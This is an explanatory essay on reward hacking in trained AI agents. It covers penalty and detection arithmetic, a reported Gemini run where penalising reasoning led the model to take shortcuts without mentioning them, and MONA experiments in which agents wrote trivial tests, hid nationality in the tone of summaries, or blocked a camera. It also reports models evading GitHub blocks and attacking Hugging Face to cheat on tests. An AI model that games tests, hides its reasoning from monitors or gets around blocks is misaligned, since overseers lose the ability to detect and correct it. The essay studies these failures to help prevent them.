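Over 100 attempts, honest work earns about 40 points and the shortcut about 50, so an agent trained to maximize points takes the shortcut. The penalty averages half a point per attempt, which is less than the shortcut gains from extra passes. A prohibition would rule out the shortcut no matter how many points it earned.

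A developer who gives no credit for passes she knows to be dishonest is penalizing each one by 1 point, and in this example that penalty is too small.

In general, let p be the chance that honest work passes, d the share of shortcuts that the monitor notices, and c the penalty. The shortcut earns 1 − dc on average, so honest work pays better only if

d × c > 1 − p

Here the right-hand side is 0.6. The table shows what the shortcut earns at different detection rates and penalties, compared with 0.4 for honest work.

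| Shortcuts noticed | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 | Honesty pays if the penalty is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.75 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 | 0.6 |

Only the product of the two numbers matters, so a monitor that notices half as many shortcuts needs a penalty twice as large.

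The right penalty also depends on how hard the task is. With a penalty of 1.5 and a detection rate of 50%, the shortcut earns 0.25 on average. An agent would then work honestly on tasks where it has more than a 25% chance of success and cheat on the rest. Something like this may happen in practice. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions. Another possible explanation is that an agent tries more things when it is stuck.

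Even with a very large penalty, detection has to be accurate, because monitors also flag some honest work. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts and the penalty is 5, honest work earns an average of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The shortcut earns even less, but an agent that hands in nothing gets 0, so it would learn not to try, as the Atari agent did after people penalised it for dying.

Better detection avoids that problem if it doesn't bring more false alarms. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear signal inside models during this kind of cheating, and probes that detect it as it happens. Developers can also try to block the shortcut. Researchers generally agree that tests that are harder to exploit lead to less cheating, but agents look for other shortcuts. Rogero recounts that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions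 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

The penalty has another effect that the averages don't show. Training reinforces whatever high-scoring runs have in common. In the first example, a shortcut scores 0 if the monitor notices it and 1 if it doesn't, and an honest repair also scores 1. Training therefore favours both shortcuts and whatever helped the unnoticed ones avoid detection.

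### A penalty that fell on words

Google's developers ran into this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before it answers. The run was small and didn't produce any model that Google released. Three figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

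- Words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The developers wanted to penalise shortcuts, but a model could avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcut and not mentioning it in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer used the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave it out.

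The 61% fall is in words about shortcuts, not the number of shortcuts. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number grew by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions, silent shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459, while admitted ones would have fallen by only a tenth, from 888 to about 801. The words may have become so much rarer because the model mentioned shortcuts briefly where it had once discussed them at length.

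A monitor that caught every admitted shortcut and no others would have caught 89% of all shortcuts at the start of the run and 64% at the end. With a penalty of 1, the average reward for a shortcut would have risen from 0.11 to 0.36, nearly as much as honest work receives in the example. These figures come from one small run and may not hold for larger models, but the change is in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

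Dragan and Popa use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a policy is easy to break by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, at least the second such accident at the company.

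Developers can still read the agent's reasoning. If it shows that the agent has found a way to exploit a test, they can fix the test without penalizing the reasoning.

### Approving a step before its results are known

All these penalties depend on someone noticing the shortcut. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that doesn't, at least for shortcuts that take several steps. In this method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an overseer scores each step by how useful they forecast it will be. The agent learns to choose the step with the best immediate reward and approval score, ignoring everything that happens afterwards.

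Ordinary training: maximize r(s, a) + the expected total of later rewards

MONA: maximize r(s, a) + the overseer's approval of a in s

In a simplified version of the paper's coding task, an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer gives the tests 1 point if they are correct, without checking whether they are thorough. The program earns 1 point if it passes those tests.

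| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average points for the program | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training credits to writing the tests | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| What MONA credits to writing the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training rewards an agent for writing trivial tests because they make its next step easier. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from writing trivial tests, even when the overseer hasn't spotted the trick. It also gains nothing from writing thorough tests unless the overseer approves of thoroughness.

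MONA deliberately uses the kind of foresight that can trap an ordinary agent at a waypoint. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state model, an agent that considered only its next step, as TAMER does, would move on from the waypoint even under full conflation, because the learned reward is slightly higher at the goal. Farquhar and colleagues cite the work of Knox and others on human foresight as complementary to their own.

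### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three settings, and gave ordinary training and MONA exactly the same feedback in each.

In the coding task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program. Another language model marked the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a program could pass them without solving the problem. It scored highly on its own tests but badly on a separate, thorough set. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but better on the thorough set. The researchers ran each method ten times. To leave room for improvement, they had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, and they believe this affected what it tried during training.

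In the second task, the agent had to judge invented loan applications without regard to nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

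With ordinary training, the agent hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with more doubt, and the monitor rarely objected. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed about the same, near the best possible without using nationality.

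This kind of concealment can occur without a penalty. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still hid the information in its tone. They suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. In the Gemini run, however, the comparison without the penalty suggests that the penalty caused the concealment.

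The third task was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for each step. The task was supposed to end once the camera had seen a box go in. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for 2 points. The MONA agent, with accurate approval, pushed in one box and finished.

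### What the method costs

A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary one. In these experiments the missing reward came mostly from cheating, so losing it did no harm. But an agent that learns only what its overseer expects to work also misses good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

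For this reason they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They thought people could probably still detect and correct cheating before it did catastrophic harm. Later events make that advice look less safe. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months in 2026 before a crash revealed it. In July the models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

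MONA also doesn't prevent a shortcut that fits into one step. In the coding task, an agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The OpenAI model's plan to report success for an empty input would also fit into one step if the overseer marked the whole program at once. Whether an agent learns such a shortcut still depends on how likely the overseer is to detect it and how heavily they penalise it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

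### When the overseer's forecast is wrong

The overseer has to base approval on their judgement of the strategy, without knowing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested the alternative in the loan task by replacing the overseer's approval with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish each case. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. Requiring approval without knowledge of the outcome also rules out the common method of grading mathematical steps by finishing a solution many times and counting the right answers.

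Expert forecasters don't necessarily solve the problem. If the overseer used a prediction market, in which people bet on how well the agent will do, traders who noticed the hidden nationality might bet on a high score because the trick works. Their bets would then count as approval of the trick. The overseer needs to know whether a step is part of a good plan, but the traders are betting on whether it will earn points.

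The agent still has a reason to make each step look good, since Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can gain by persuading a human overseer that an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its step could help the overseer, but it would also make the overseer easier to persuade.

An overseer's honest mistake also does harm. If the overseer were the rater who believed in a hidden exit from the treasure grid, she would approve of every step to the left, and the robot would end up pushing against the wall. Ordinary training on the real reward would eventually teach the robot that the treasure lies to the right. MONA prevents that correction because it excludes later results from training.

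A compromise is to let the agent learn from the next few rewards as well as from approval. In the camera task, the researchers added random errors to the approval until an agent that considered only one step no longer did the task reliably. Looking further ahead restored good performance, even with large errors. The agent finished the task without cheating when it looked ahead within a certain range, but it blocked the camera when it looked beyond that range.
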